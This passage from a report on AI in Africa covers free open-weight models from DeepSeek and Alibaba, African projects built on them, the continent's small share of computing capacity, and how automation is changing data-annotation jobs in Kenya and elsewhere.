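The link between contributing data and benefiting from it is much closer for African languages. Speech recognition in Ewe would be worse without Ghanaian recordings, and Ewe speakers are the ones who would use it. Contributors in Ghana can reasonably count a better free tool as part of their return, though it helps Ewe speakers who recorded nothing just as much.

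### Free models from China

China's largest contribution to African AI may be the models its companies give away. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them for profit. DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that Africans use DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to the lack of subscription fees and partly to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. The exact multiple may be unreliable, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and based the estimate on its own data.

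DeepSeek's downloadable model gives users much more control than its chatbot does. Someone who uses the chatbot sends questions to DeepSeek's servers in China and depends on the company to keep the service running. Someone who downloads the model can run it in Accra, keep the data there and change how it works, and DeepSeek can't take the copy back.

African groups have built their own models on Chinese and American ones. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, started from Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and paid Alibaba nothing. It trained two models, called Sunflower, on texts in 31 Ugandan languages. When Sunflower came out in 2025, it handled most of those languages better than the leading commercial models did. Jacaranda Health, which sends advice to pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, built its Swahili model on Meta's Llama.

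Free open-weight models like Qwen probably save African developers far more than Chinese companies have ever paid African annotators, though neither sum is known. Training one from scratch would cost many millions of dollars. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months, with a Chinese model leading the open ones.

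Like access to ChatGPT, however, the free models from Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't depend on African contributions. The companies release them to win users and influence everywhere, and may stop when it no longer suits them. If they did, a team in Kampala could keep its existing copy but would fall behind as newer models came out. Using the model also means accepting its faults, including Chinese censorship on some political questions.

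### Africa's share of computing power

A free model still needs a computer to run on, and the full version of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop or an ordinary server. The world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced in 2025 that it would install 12,000 Nvidia chips across five African countries over several years. If each one equals an H100, that is 0.07 per cent of the world total, on a continent with about 18 per cent of the world's people.

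Most African start-ups therefore rent computing power from foreign companies, but they can still make money. If a company in Lagos sells a service for $100 and pays $20 to OpenAI or a cloud provider, $80 stays with its staff, local suppliers and owners, a far better split than Sama's labellers got. The start-up does poorly on the control test because the supplier can raise its price, withdraw a model or launch a competing product, and the start-up has few ways to object.

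Data ownership is also a problem for annotation companies founded in Africa. Dan Njiriri founded Lish AI Labs in Nakuru, Kenya, so that Africans would own more of the work behind AI. The company employs 50 to 300 people at a time, depending on its contracts, and has trained more than 10,000. Njiriri's one regret is that most of the data its workers produce belongs to clients.

### What automation does to annotation jobs

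AI systems now do much of the simple labelling that people used to do. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in 2023 that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than online crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Companies can have a model label everything and pay people only to check the doubtful cases. If people check one image in ten, an order that used to take 1,000 hours of work takes about 100, and employment stays the same only if clients order ten times as many images.

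Demand has grown quickly, but mostly for other kinds of data. 虎嗅网 describes a shift from labels to practice tasks for models, simulated software to attempt them in, and programs that check the answers. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that developers spend more on high-quality human data than on computing power for the final training run. So AI training still depends on people, but the money increasingly goes to programmers, doctors and lawyers.

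Some Africans can compete for that work. Mindrift already recruits graduates in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, though it often has no tasks for them. Others have moved up within annotation. Susan Muringi Irungu joined Lish in 2023 without knowing what data annotation was. She now trains others, including people in the Kakuma and Dadaab refugee camps, but her job depends on there being annotators to train.

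Automation doesn't always go as far as companies expect. In *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, Ahmed (2026) describes how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service employees. A year later, its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on costs had reduced quality, and Klarna started hiring people again. Ahmed expects people to keep handling the unusual and sensitive cases. African outsourcing firms could do that work, although there may be far less of it than there was routine work.

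Data work in African languages should last longest because AI is worst at it. A model that writes poor Fon can't reliably check another model's Fon, so developers will need Fon speakers for some years after they stop needing people to outline cars in images. How many they hire will depend on how much anyone is willing to spend on a language with two million speakers in Benin.
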